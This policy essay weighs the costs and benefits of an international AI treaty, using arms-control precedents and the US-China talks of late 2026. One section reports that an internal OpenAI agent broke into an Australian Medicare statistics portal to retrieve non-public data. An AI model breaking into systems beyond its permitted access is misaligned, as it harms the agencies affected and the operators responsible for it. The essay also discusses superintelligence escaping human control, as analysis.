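The MIRI draft would require much more than declarations. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations, according to MIRI's *Summary*. The 10²⁴ limit is low by current standards. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than ten times as much computation, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much.

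Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might have that many. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the 16 would need about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and five years to reach the banned level. Clusters kept outside monitored facilities under this rule would therefore be too small to break the ban quickly, but the rule would also affect many researchers who could never train a frontier model.

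An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by unanimous agreement. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, inspect facilities and update the two thresholds for training runs. A developer whose training run fell between the thresholds would have to report its code and data and get approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The technical body could pause the run if it found the results alarming. A facility would have to close if inspectors couldn't verify what its chips were doing.

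The draft would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limits on hardware. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a single chip could do the work that now takes 16 after about two and a half years. Inspectors would then have to look for individual chips, and eventually for ordinary home computers. Restricting research would avoid this, but officials would have to monitor what scientists study.

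Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Interviewing 20,000 researchers for half a day twice a year, with two officials at each interview, would take about 180 full-time officials. The expense would be a minor concern compared with many researchers' objections to having a government decide which ideas they may work on.

Inspections would be expensive, because inspectors would at first need continuous access to the chips. If 500 facilities were monitored, with two inspectors at each every day, inspectors would spend 365,000 days a year on site, 26 times as many as IAEA inspectors spend in the field. At the IAEA's average cost per day, this would come to $5.1 billion a year. The true figure might be much lower, since inspectors who lived near a facility would travel less and spend more of their time on site.

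Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would also give up beneficial AI capabilities, end the American lead in AI, risk leaking sensitive information, and cause losses for industry and financial markets. They accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but they think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule because it could give a handful of people control of the technology.

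The draft tries to limit these losses. People could continue to use existing models, and developers could build specialised systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues also chose not to require states to destroy existing chips, although destroying them would give other states more time to react if one country broke out of the agreement. But the halt could last for decades, so even a small yearly loss could add up to a very large one.

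### A treaty that only requires incident reports

At the other extreme, a treaty might only require governments to report serious AI incidents to one another. It would need a small secretariat to receive reports, pass them on and organise meetings. The Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat is a useful comparison for this part of the cost because it handles reports but doesn't inspect anyone. Its draft budget for 2027 is about $1.28 million, of which states would pay $915,270 and Switzerland would provide the rest in kind (ATT Secretariat, 2026).

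An AI secretariat that had to pass on urgent warnings at night would cost more, perhaps several million dollars. National offices would probably cost even more. If 50 states each employed four officials at $150,000 each, they would spend $30 million a year. Companies would have to investigate incidents, but a responsible company would do most of that anyway. Companies could still train models of any size, so people would lose almost none of AI's benefits.

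| | Incident reports only | Declarations and visits | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| International staff and inspectors | A few million dollars a year | About $245 million | Perhaps several billion |
| National implementation | Small offices | Inspection and enforcement in states with large data centres | Control of chips, training and some research |
| Cost to companies | Reports and investigations | Reports, security and possible interruptions | Many training runs banned; clusters moved |
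| Forgone benefits | Very small | Small | Potentially trillions over a decade |

Governments can start with one of these options and move to another later. MIRI itself suggests that the United States and China begin by sharing limited information and giving notice of major training runs, which would cost far less than the full agreement.

### Comparison with AI investment

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest roughly $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI data centres and the chips inside them. The illustrative inspectorate would cost about 0.035% of that. Even $5.1 billion for the inspectors in MIRI's draft would be less than 1%. The cost of inspectors is therefore not a credible reason for governments to refuse a treaty.

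However small the ratio, $245 million a year would be wasted if the inspectors couldn't detect cheating or the treaty covered only companies that would have behaved safely anyway. The same sum would pay for nearly three institutes like Britain's, and a government should ask whether those would reduce the danger more.

The ratio also leaves out forgone benefits, the largest cost of a strict treaty. Companies invest $700 billion because they expect AI to earn even more. If they are right, a limit on training would be expensive, even though inspectors cost little compared with that investment.

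## How far a treaty would reduce the danger

An AI treaty is worthwhile only if it makes developers or governments behave more safely. It could set common tests, limit dangerous systems, speed up warnings about incidents, ease the pressure to cut safety work, or slow the spread of dangerous models to criminals and terrorists. Each benefit depends on assumptions that may be false.

### What would have to be true

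A company that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. If a treaty made both companies spend the three months, neither would lose customers to the other by testing. But this works only if competition is why companies cut testing short, since a developer that considers the tests pointless will do them badly whatever its rivals do. American developers compete mostly with one another, so an American law could relieve much of this pressure without a treaty. A treaty would add a similar rule for Chinese developers.

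Common tests reduce danger only if they find a model's dangerous abilities and someone then fixes the model or withholds it. A single test would save companies from repeating similar work for every government, but every government would then miss the same dangers. Suppose five countries share a test that misses a dangerous ability 40% of the time. If they instead used five unrelated tests with the same miss rate, all five would miss it only about 1% of the time. Real tests overlap, so the difference would be smaller, but it is still a reason to agree on minimum standards and let each country design its own tests.

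A limit on the size of training runs helps if size is a good guide to how dangerous a model will be, and if every developer able to exceed the limit has to obey it. Even then, the limit only delays the danger unless researchers use the time to learn how to make larger models safe. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of MIRI propose an international halt on frontier AI. They think the necessary research might take decades, and they list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of their proposal.

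Dangerous models can spread when developers release them openly or thieves steal them. The defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, note that open equivalents of OpenAI's models GPT-3 and DALL·E appeared after 14 and 15 months. Delaying this spread is useful if governments and companies spend the extra time on defence, for instance by fixing software flaws that a new model can find. It is less useful if defence is very difficult, as Barnett and Scher believe it is for biological weapons.

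The danger depends most on the least careful country. Suppose four countries each have a 5% yearly chance of losing a dangerous model to thieves, and a fifth has a 30% chance. The chance of at least one theft in a given year is 43%. If the four careful countries cut their own risk to 1%, that chance falls to 33%, but if the fifth cuts its risk to 5% instead, it falls to 23%. A treaty on model security would therefore achieve much less if it attracted only countries that were already careful.

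### The OpenAI agent in Australia

Warnings about incidents matter because a government may be unable to find or stop the cause of harm that starts abroad. It can outlaw breaking into its computers, but its police can't search a data centre in another country without that country's help. It can fine foreign companies that sell to its citizens or shut them out of its market, but it has almost no power over foreign criminals, military laboratories or developers with no customers in the country.

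On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

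OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. The table compares these delays with what might have happened if a treaty had required companies to report such a breach, within 72 hours of discovering it, to a contact point staffed day and night.

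| Stage | Actual delay | Delay with a reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Up to 54 days |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email | At least 29 days | 3 days |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | Perhaps 1 day |

If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the duty would have cut the total from 92 days to about 58. Part of that reduction would have come from a shorter delay in Canberra. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and Information Age reports that staff first noticed the email almost 36 hours later.

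A reporting duty could not have prevented the breach or shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed it, which made up most of the delay. OpenAI found the breach by looking back through billions of runs, and the Australian government's own systems failed to detect it. A duty that begins at discovery may even discourage companies from looking for breaches. A treaty would achieve more if it also required developers to review their agents' actions within, say, a week. The Nordic call asks for tests before a model's public release, but these might not have helped either, because OpenAI was using this agent internally.

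Australia could demand reports from OpenAI without a treaty by making them a condition of doing business in the country, and its government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. A treaty would add more when the developer has no business in the country that suffers the harm, or when the two governments distrust each other. But governments can pass on only what they know, so a treaty would probably have produced a faster warning in this case only if American law had required OpenAI to report the breach.

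### Evidence on whether treaties work

These benefits also depend on states doing what they promised. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, PNAS, 2022) reviewed quantitative studies of treaties with more than two members. The team searched 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. About 82 of these gave enough detail for a combined statistical analysis, and the team analysed 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

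The studies measured outcomes ranging from child labour to migration, so the team made the results comparable by converting each one into a z-statistic. This is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). An effect of 10 with a standard error of 5 and an effect of 1 with a standard error of 0.5 both give a z-statistic of 2. The statistic therefore measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how much good a treaty did.

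Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no significant intended effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. In these fields, treaties seemed to work better if they had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties from smaller negotiations also tended to do better.

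These findings count against agreements like the European convention, which relies on reports and conferences and has no penalties. They are weaker evidence against a limit on frontier training. The review excluded treaties between two countries, so it left out most of the arms control between Washington and Moscow, which is the closest precedent for a deal between the United States and China. A treaty can also appear ineffective because too little research has been done on it. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that many of the treaties either failed or lacked rigorous study.

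Fujimoto and Benz are more positive about nuclear arms control, which they say made war less likely and potentially less severe by removing weapons that could destabilise a crisis. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. Showing that arms control prevented a war is much harder, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Its achievements can also be temporary. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

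### The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a much more visible result. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), confirmed in July 2023 that states had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, a total of 72,304 tonnes. Almost all of it belonged to Russia, which had declared about 40,000 tonnes, and the United States, which had declared nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*.

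Destroying declared chemical weapons was slow and expensive. The United States was supposed to finish in ten years but needed 26. Germany, which had no chemical weapons of its own, contributed more than €350 million towards destroying other countries' declared stocks, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Milestone along the way to disarmament*.

The OPCW could only confirm the destruction of weapons that states had declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks on Syrian towns. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, years after the attacks. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW announced that Russia's declared stockpile was gone, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Britain, with a nerve agent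 of a type developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it.

The convention has still done a lot of good, since 72,304 tonnes of poison no longer exist, but it doesn't deserve all the credit. In 1985, 12 years before the convention took effect, the US Congress ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile. The treaty probably helped to keep the work going and certainly let other countries check it, but many of the American weapons might have been destroyed without it.

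### States that would have complied anyway

States choose which treaties to join, and they often choose ones that require little they weren't already doing. High compliance may therefore show only that members chose treaties that were easy to follow, which researchers call the selection problem.

Suppose 60 of 100 countries already test their AI models, and a treaty then requires testing. Fifty of these countries join, along with ten that don't test, and five of those ten start testing because of the treaty. Now 55 of the 60 members test (92%), as do 10 of the 40 non-members (25%). The treaty raised testing among its members by about 8 percentage points, from 50 countries to 55, but someone who simply compared members with non-members would put the effect at 67 points.

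Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, compare treaties to school orchestras. An orchestra that rehearses less can avoid mistakes by choosing easier music, so counting its mistakes won't show what it lost by rehearsing less. Downs and his colleagues measure a treaty's "depth" by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done, and argue that deeper treaties need stronger punishments.

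Their trade model shows how quickly this need can grow. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can punish cheating by temporarily suspending cooperation. To sustain a 5% tariff cut, they must threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods. Even a threat to end cooperation permanently can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the same reasoning applies to AI. Good compliance with a duty to report incidents would be very weak evidence of whether states would obey a limit on frontier training.

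Selection doesn't prove that treaties are useless. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined the problem in research on an International Monetary Fund rule. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that selection bias is a real difficulty, but replied that a treaty can both attract cooperative states and change what they do, as it does in the testing example.

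### AI and the conditions for successful arms control

Lamberth and Scharre predict whether an arms control agreement will succeed from how desirable and how feasible it is. Arms control is more desirable when a weapon has little military value and people see it as cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising. It is more feasible when the rule is clear, states can obey it and check that others do, and few countries need to take part. The table applies these conditions to chemical weapons and to a limit on frontier training.

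| Condition | Chemical weapons | Limit on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Mostly met | Not met, since governments expect large advantages |
| Widespread revulsion or fear | Met | Disputed |
| Clear rule | Met by a complete ban | Met by a compute threshold, until better algorithms make it outdated |
| States can obey | Met, though slowly | Met if governments control their developers |
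| States can check one another | Met for declared stocks, less so for secret ones | Possible, but only with a lot of access |
| Few countries needed | Not met | Met at first, less so as training gets cheaper |

Military value is the factor least favorable to a treaty on AI. Lamberth and Scharre use it to explain why most states gave up chemical weapons but not nuclear ones. Nuclear weapons are far more terrible, but they are also far more useful to the states that have them. If governments see frontier AI as similarly useful, they may not accept limits on it even if fear of it is widespread.

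Clear rules are hard to write without leaving loopholes. Before the First World War, states banned poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles. Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915, which the wording technically allowed. An AI developer might similarly split one large training run into several smaller ones to stay under a limit, so a treaty would have to count related runs together.

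States also find it hard to keep rules that they can break by accident. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint ended. A ban on AI attacks against other countries' computers could fail in the same way, because an agent might break it without anyone ordering an attack, as happened in Australia. A limit on training would be much harder to break by accident, because assembling 100,000 chips is a deliberate act.

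Lamberth and Scharre, writing about military AI, add that a state could show inspectors a permitted system and update its software after they left. They are more hopeful about controlling chips, partly because the controls can work despite some leaks, since a smuggler with a few hundred chips still can't train a frontier model quickly. They also think an agreement's legal status matters little, and that states hold back mostly because they fear others will respond in kind. If so, an informal understanding between two rivals could reduce danger more than a binding treaty whose members ignore violations.

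### National laws and company pledges

A treaty should get credit only for what it adds to alternatives such as national law. A country can pass its own AI law without waiting for a rival to agree, and the United States can do so without the 67 senators needed to approve a treaty. A country's courts can also punish companies directly, which a treaty body normally can't. The United States could regulate most of the world's leading developers this way. But its law would not bind Chinese developers, some companies might move abroad to escape it, and a later Congress could repeal it.

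Voluntary pledges are quicker still. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each company. The average score was 53%, or 54% in the published version. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

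Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This is worrying if theft is one of the main ways that dangerous models could spread. But Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they couldn't find public evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some of the 11 also do little model development. The researchers counted evidence only up to December 2024, five months after Apple signed.

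The 53% therefore measures what companies visibly did, and doesn't mean they broke almost half of their promises. It may also overstate the pledges' effect, because a company that tested its models would score well even if it had always planned to test them. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments, tailored to each kind of company, with evidence that the public can check. Negotiators should seek the same in a treaty, because a vague duty without checks would be little better than a pledge.

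### Disagreement about the danger

Barnett and Scher think that superintelligence built soon would by default escape human control and probably cause human extinction. In their judgement, the risk of losing control is low under their proposed halt and high under either an American government project or today's light regulation. McBride, Thierer and Kratsios take such warnings far less seriously.

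The Australian incident is unlikely to settle this. Someone who fears a loss of control can point out that an agent with a harmless task broke into a government computer and that nobody noticed for weeks. A sceptic can reply that the known harm was small, and that OpenAI found the breach and reported it without a treaty.

The dispute affects both which treaty is worth having and how much it is worth. If the main danger is a future superintelligence, a limit on training could matter enormously, while incident reports would help only a little. If the main danger is criminals using models that already exist, a limit on training would come too late, and better security and defences would do more. A government that expects no more than occasional breaches like the Australian one might want only fast incident reports.

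### False confidence

A weak treaty could also leave people less safe. A government might cut the budget of its own testing institute because other countries had promised to test, or voters might stop asking for stricter laws because the problem seemed under control. The Soviet Union's secret breach of the Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of relying on such promises.

Hoffman and colleagues' review includes studies that associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed it for diplomatic rewards while facing few consequences for ignoring it. Because states choose whether to join, it is hard to say whether the treaty caused the harm. But a government could easily use an AI treaty in the same way, to look responsible without changing anything.

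Governments can avoid false confidence if they keep their own tests and defences after joining, and if the treaty's officials publish what they could not check. Under a treaty on incident reports, for example, the officials could list the developers that had never filed a report. Some of those developers would have had no incidents, but others might not have looked for any.

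## What a treaty reveals about other states' AI

A government could gain from an AI treaty even if it made nobody behave more safely, because the members would learn about one another's AI. Even the size of the American lead is in doubt. In September 2026 President Trump said it was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people said two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Finke used an estimate of around seven months.

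Governments already know a lot about foreign AI from other sources, though, so the benefit of a treaty is only what it adds.

### What members would have to disclose

Treaty members can learn about one another's AI in several ways. On fixed dates, each state can submit a data declaration listing what it has, such as its large data centres and the chips in each. A notification reports a single event, such as the start of a large training run or a serious incident. Inspectors can check both on site, and sensors can detect changes between visits. At regular meetings, officials can ask about odd entries before assuming a violation.

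| Subject | What states can learn without a treaty | What a treaty could add | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales by foreign makers; estimates of domestic production | Totals that inspectors can check | Hidden chips, and how well developers use the rest |
| Data centres | Location, size and rough power use of large sites | Stated purpose, and visits inside | Small or disguised sites |
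| Large training runs | Guesses from power use, papers and leaks | Date, place and number of operations | How capable the model will be |
| Test results | Tests of models that companies have released | Results for models still in the laboratory | Whether the tests brought out everything the model can do |
| Incidents | Harm at home, and news reports | Early notice of incidents abroad | Incidents that nobody noticed |

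Suppose American analysts have already found 45 of China's 50 largest AI data centres. A complete declaration would reveal only five more. But leaving sites out would be risky for China, because it wouldn't know which five the analysts had missed. If it omitted one site at random, there would be a 90% chance that the analysts already knew about it. Declarations are therefore most useful to a state with good intelligence of its own to check them against.

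### Why counting chips is not enough

The number of chips a country has limits what it can train. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about eight years on 1,000 advanced chips, so if a count found only that many, other governments could safely rule out such a run this year.

Below that ceiling, the chip count is only a rough guide to capability. Suppose one country has a million chips and uses 20% of them for its largest training run, while another has 300,000 and uses 60%. The first country has more than three times as many chips, but its run uses 200,000 and the second country's uses 180,000. If the second country's algorithms are 25% more efficient, it will probably end up with the better model.

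Efficiency gains also make the ceiling less useful each year. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as in the estimate MIRI's draft treaty cites, then after five years those 1,000 chips could reach in about 12 days the capability that would take them eight years today.

Even perfect inspections of hardware would leave a large margin of error in estimates of another country's AI progress. Suppose inspectors count every chip, but the country's algorithms could be three times more or less efficient than they think. If better chips and algorithms together made the leading training runs ten times more effective each year, a factor of three would equal almost six months of progress, so the inspectors could misjudge a seven-month lead by nearly its whole length.

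A country can also get a frontier model without a large training run by stealing the weights. Test results would measure capability more directly than chips do, but a government could submit an older model, and testers can miss abilities that a more skilful user would find.

### What states already know

Some of the best information about Chinese AI comes from Chinese developers, who publish papers and release many of their models for anyone to download and test. In September 2025 a US government testing centre evaluated models from DeepSeek and judged them behind the best American ones. But released models may lag behind those a laboratory is using internally.

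Trade data are becoming less useful for tracking China's chips. On 20 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own supply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions four days earlier, including on Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. American officials can count the chips they license for export but have no such record of chips made in China. As China makes more of its own chips, American officials will probably have more to learn from a treaty.

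Spies can discover things that satellites and sales records can't, such as a laboratory's plans. But their reports are hard to check, and publishing them may expose the source, so a government would struggle to use them to convince an ally or a sceptical legislature. Data exchanged under a treaty would be easier to discuss, at least with the state that supplied them.

The United States and China have large intelligence services, so they would probably learn less from each fact a treaty revealed than Kenya or Norway would. But smaller countries would benefit only if the treaty gave them the data, and the two leading states might insist on keeping the details to themselves.

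### What New START revealed about nuclear weapons

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *Fears of nuclear arms race rise as US-Russia treaty expires*).

Under New START, each country could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites without any. In the first 15 months the two countries exchanged more than 2,300 notifications, or about five a day, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). By early 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. They also exchanged weapons totals twice a year. Russia's total for 1 March 2022 was 1,474 deployed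 warheads on 526 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*.

These totals were precise partly because the negotiators had agreed on how to count. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry many more. An AI treaty would need similar rules, for example on how to count an older chip or several related training runs.

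The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's part in the data exchanges and inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine and wanted Britain and France to join arms control talks. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that the United States called the suspension "legally invalid" and announced countermeasures. Both countries said they would still respect the treaty's limits on weapons.

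Without the notifications, the United States no longer had an exact figure for Russia's warheads but could still estimate it fairly well. The U.S. State Department (2025) said it had lost "a principal means of obtaining information" on how Russia was eliminating and converting weapons, and could no longer detail Russia's totals or certify its compliance. It judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have gone slightly over it, but had "high confidence" that Russia had not carried out any large-scale activity above the limits.

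Deep Cuts, a group of American, German and Russian arms control experts, thought that satellites could probably verify the limits on missiles and launchers, but that the warhead limit would be harder to verify without notifications and inspections. One missile can carry several warheads, and a satellite can't see inside its nose. Satellites can't see inside AI data centres either.

In September 2025 Russia offered to respect the limits for another year after the treaty ended. Trump said the offer "sounds like a good idea", but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired in February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The offer covered the limits themselves, so it might not have restored the lost data.

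American officials disagreed about how much the expiry mattered. Trump called New START badly negotiated and said that it was "being grossly violated". In a letter to the secretary of state, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) also complained that the treaty had constrained the United States while Russia broke it. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, was more worried about losing the limits. She warned senators that if the United States ignored the Russian offer and began adding warheads, Russia could add them faster, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

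Congress lost information too. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, points out that while the treaty was in force, the government had to report to the Senate each year on Russia's arsenal and certify that American satellites could monitor Russian compliance.

A state that relies on a treaty for information can lose that information when relations worsen, which may be when the state needs it most. If China stopped declaring its training runs, Washington might treat the silence as a warning but could easily misread it, because China's reasons might have little to do with AI. Russia's stated reasons for suspending New START, for example, mostly concerned the war in Ukraine.

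### What the test-ban network detects

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has produced useful information without entering into force. Its signatories planned a network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and about 90% of these now operate. The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea carried out between 2006 and 2017. The first was small, with an explosive force of less than 1,000 tonnes of TNT, but more than 20 stations recorded it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon from the explosion, which confirmed that it was nuclear. More than 100 stations recorded the much larger test of 2017.

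Seismologists in the United States, Japan and South Korea also detected these tests with their own instruments, so the world would have known about them without the network. The network mainly added a shared record. A country without its own sensors gets the same data as the United States, and North Korea's defenders can't dismiss the evidence as an American invention.

Signatories can use the network before the treaty is in force, but they can't demand an on-site inspection. They had to agree on a text, set up an organisation and pay for it before they had a network. The US Senate rejected the treaty, but the network is a product of it.

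An AI treaty couldn't copy most of this, because monitoring devices would have to sit inside data centres, where the host could disconnect them. Information about AI would depend on the host's continued consent, as information about nuclear forces did under New START. North Korea, by contrast, couldn't stop its explosions from shaking the ground under foreign stations.

### When knowledge calms a race and when it speeds one up

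In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles, and US intelligence analysts forecast that it might soon have hundreds. By September 1961, partly because of satellite photographs, the analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States had already planned a large build-up in response to the imagined "missile gap", and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Accurate information a few years earlier might have prevented some of the spending on that build-up.

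But accurate information can also alarm the side that is behind. In October 1961 an American official publicly described how far ahead the United States really was. The next year Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to narrow the gap quickly.

An AI developer in the lead could respond either way to information. Suppose a government is ahead of its rival and must decide whether to spend six months on safety tests. Finishing first is worth 10 to it, and finishing second is worth 4. If it skips the tests, it will finish first, but it runs a 40% risk of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. Skipping is therefore worth 6. Testing is worth 10 if the government's lead is longer than six months and 4 if it is shorter.

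If a government doesn't know how long its lead is, testing is the better choice only if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the lead exceeds six months. The table shows what happens if the government then learns the exact length of its lead.

| Chance that the lead exceeds six months | Choice without information | Risk of disaster without information | Risk of disaster with information |
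|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Skip the tests | 40% | 32% |
| 50% | Test | 0% | 20% |

Information makes the fearful government in the first row safer, because it sometimes learns that it has time to test. The more confident government in the second row becomes more dangerous, because it sometimes learns that it has no time to test. Both governments expect to do better with the information than without it. The confident government's expected payoff rises from 7 to 8, while people in other countries face a new 20% risk of disaster. Governments may therefore want to exchange information that makes the world less safe.

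*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, reaches a more pessimistic result. In its model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI, the danger rises as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

A treaty can avoid some of this harm if it combines disclosure with a duty to act safely. If both countries had to test for six months and each could check that the other did, a government with a short lead would have less reason to skip its tests.

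The subject of the information also matters. A government may hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, but slow down if it learns that AI systems are escaping human control. As in the two-state example of a race, a government that sees a larger shared danger needs less trust in its rival to prefer restraint. Incident reports are probably safer to exchange than measurements of who is ahead, although a serious incident may also reveal how capable a model is.

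### The US-China talks from September to December 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China began to exchange information on AI without a treaty. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry then said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. On the same day, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is".

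After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments said they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* gives the Chinese foreign ministry's account, which matches the American one on these points. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that neither government said what would count as an incident or what a notification would contain.

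On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be useful, but a government can explain its tests for the ability to design biological weapons without revealing its newest model's results.

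Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent described their unwritten understanding on military AI, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If a human commander launched an operation and a drone then chose its own targets, this would break the first promise but not the second.

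The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control but mentions neither military decisions nor the incident channel. Part of the idea dates from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make decisions on using nuclear weapons, as Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, points out. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

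Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, a surprising change of tone after his remarks in Shenzhen against regulation. He gave no details about the guardrails or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working.

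| Arrangement | What each government could learn | What it would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Whatever the other chooses to report | Incidents the other hides or hasn't noticed |
| Exchange of testing practices | How the other looks for dangerous abilities | What its latest models can do |
| Understanding on military decisions | The other's stated intention | Whether its armed forces act on it |
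| Regular dialogue | What worries the other, and whom to call | Its number of chips or the size of its training runs |

These arrangements could provide much of the benefit of fast warnings. In an emergency, both governments would want to prevent a misunderstanding, and they could call each other without a treaty. The dialogue could also help officials prepare. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that there was still a lack of concrete scenarios for how an AI error might start or escalate a war. American and Chinese officials could work through such scenarios together without revealing anything about their models.

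The talks would reveal very little about capabilities, however, because neither government has offered to disclose its chips or training runs. Trump seems unlikely to do so soon. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September. He has a point if the lead is as large as he thinks, but he would be relying on American intelligence agencies to notice if it shrank.

If China reports nothing on an optional channel for a year, American officials won't know whether it had no incidents or chose not to report them. New START listed the events each country had to report, so a missing notification could be evidence of a breach. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December, and could agree on a similar list for AI, with deadlines, without waiting for a treaty. Either government could still ignore the list, but the other would then have a specific omission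 to complain about.

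## Weighing the costs against the benefits

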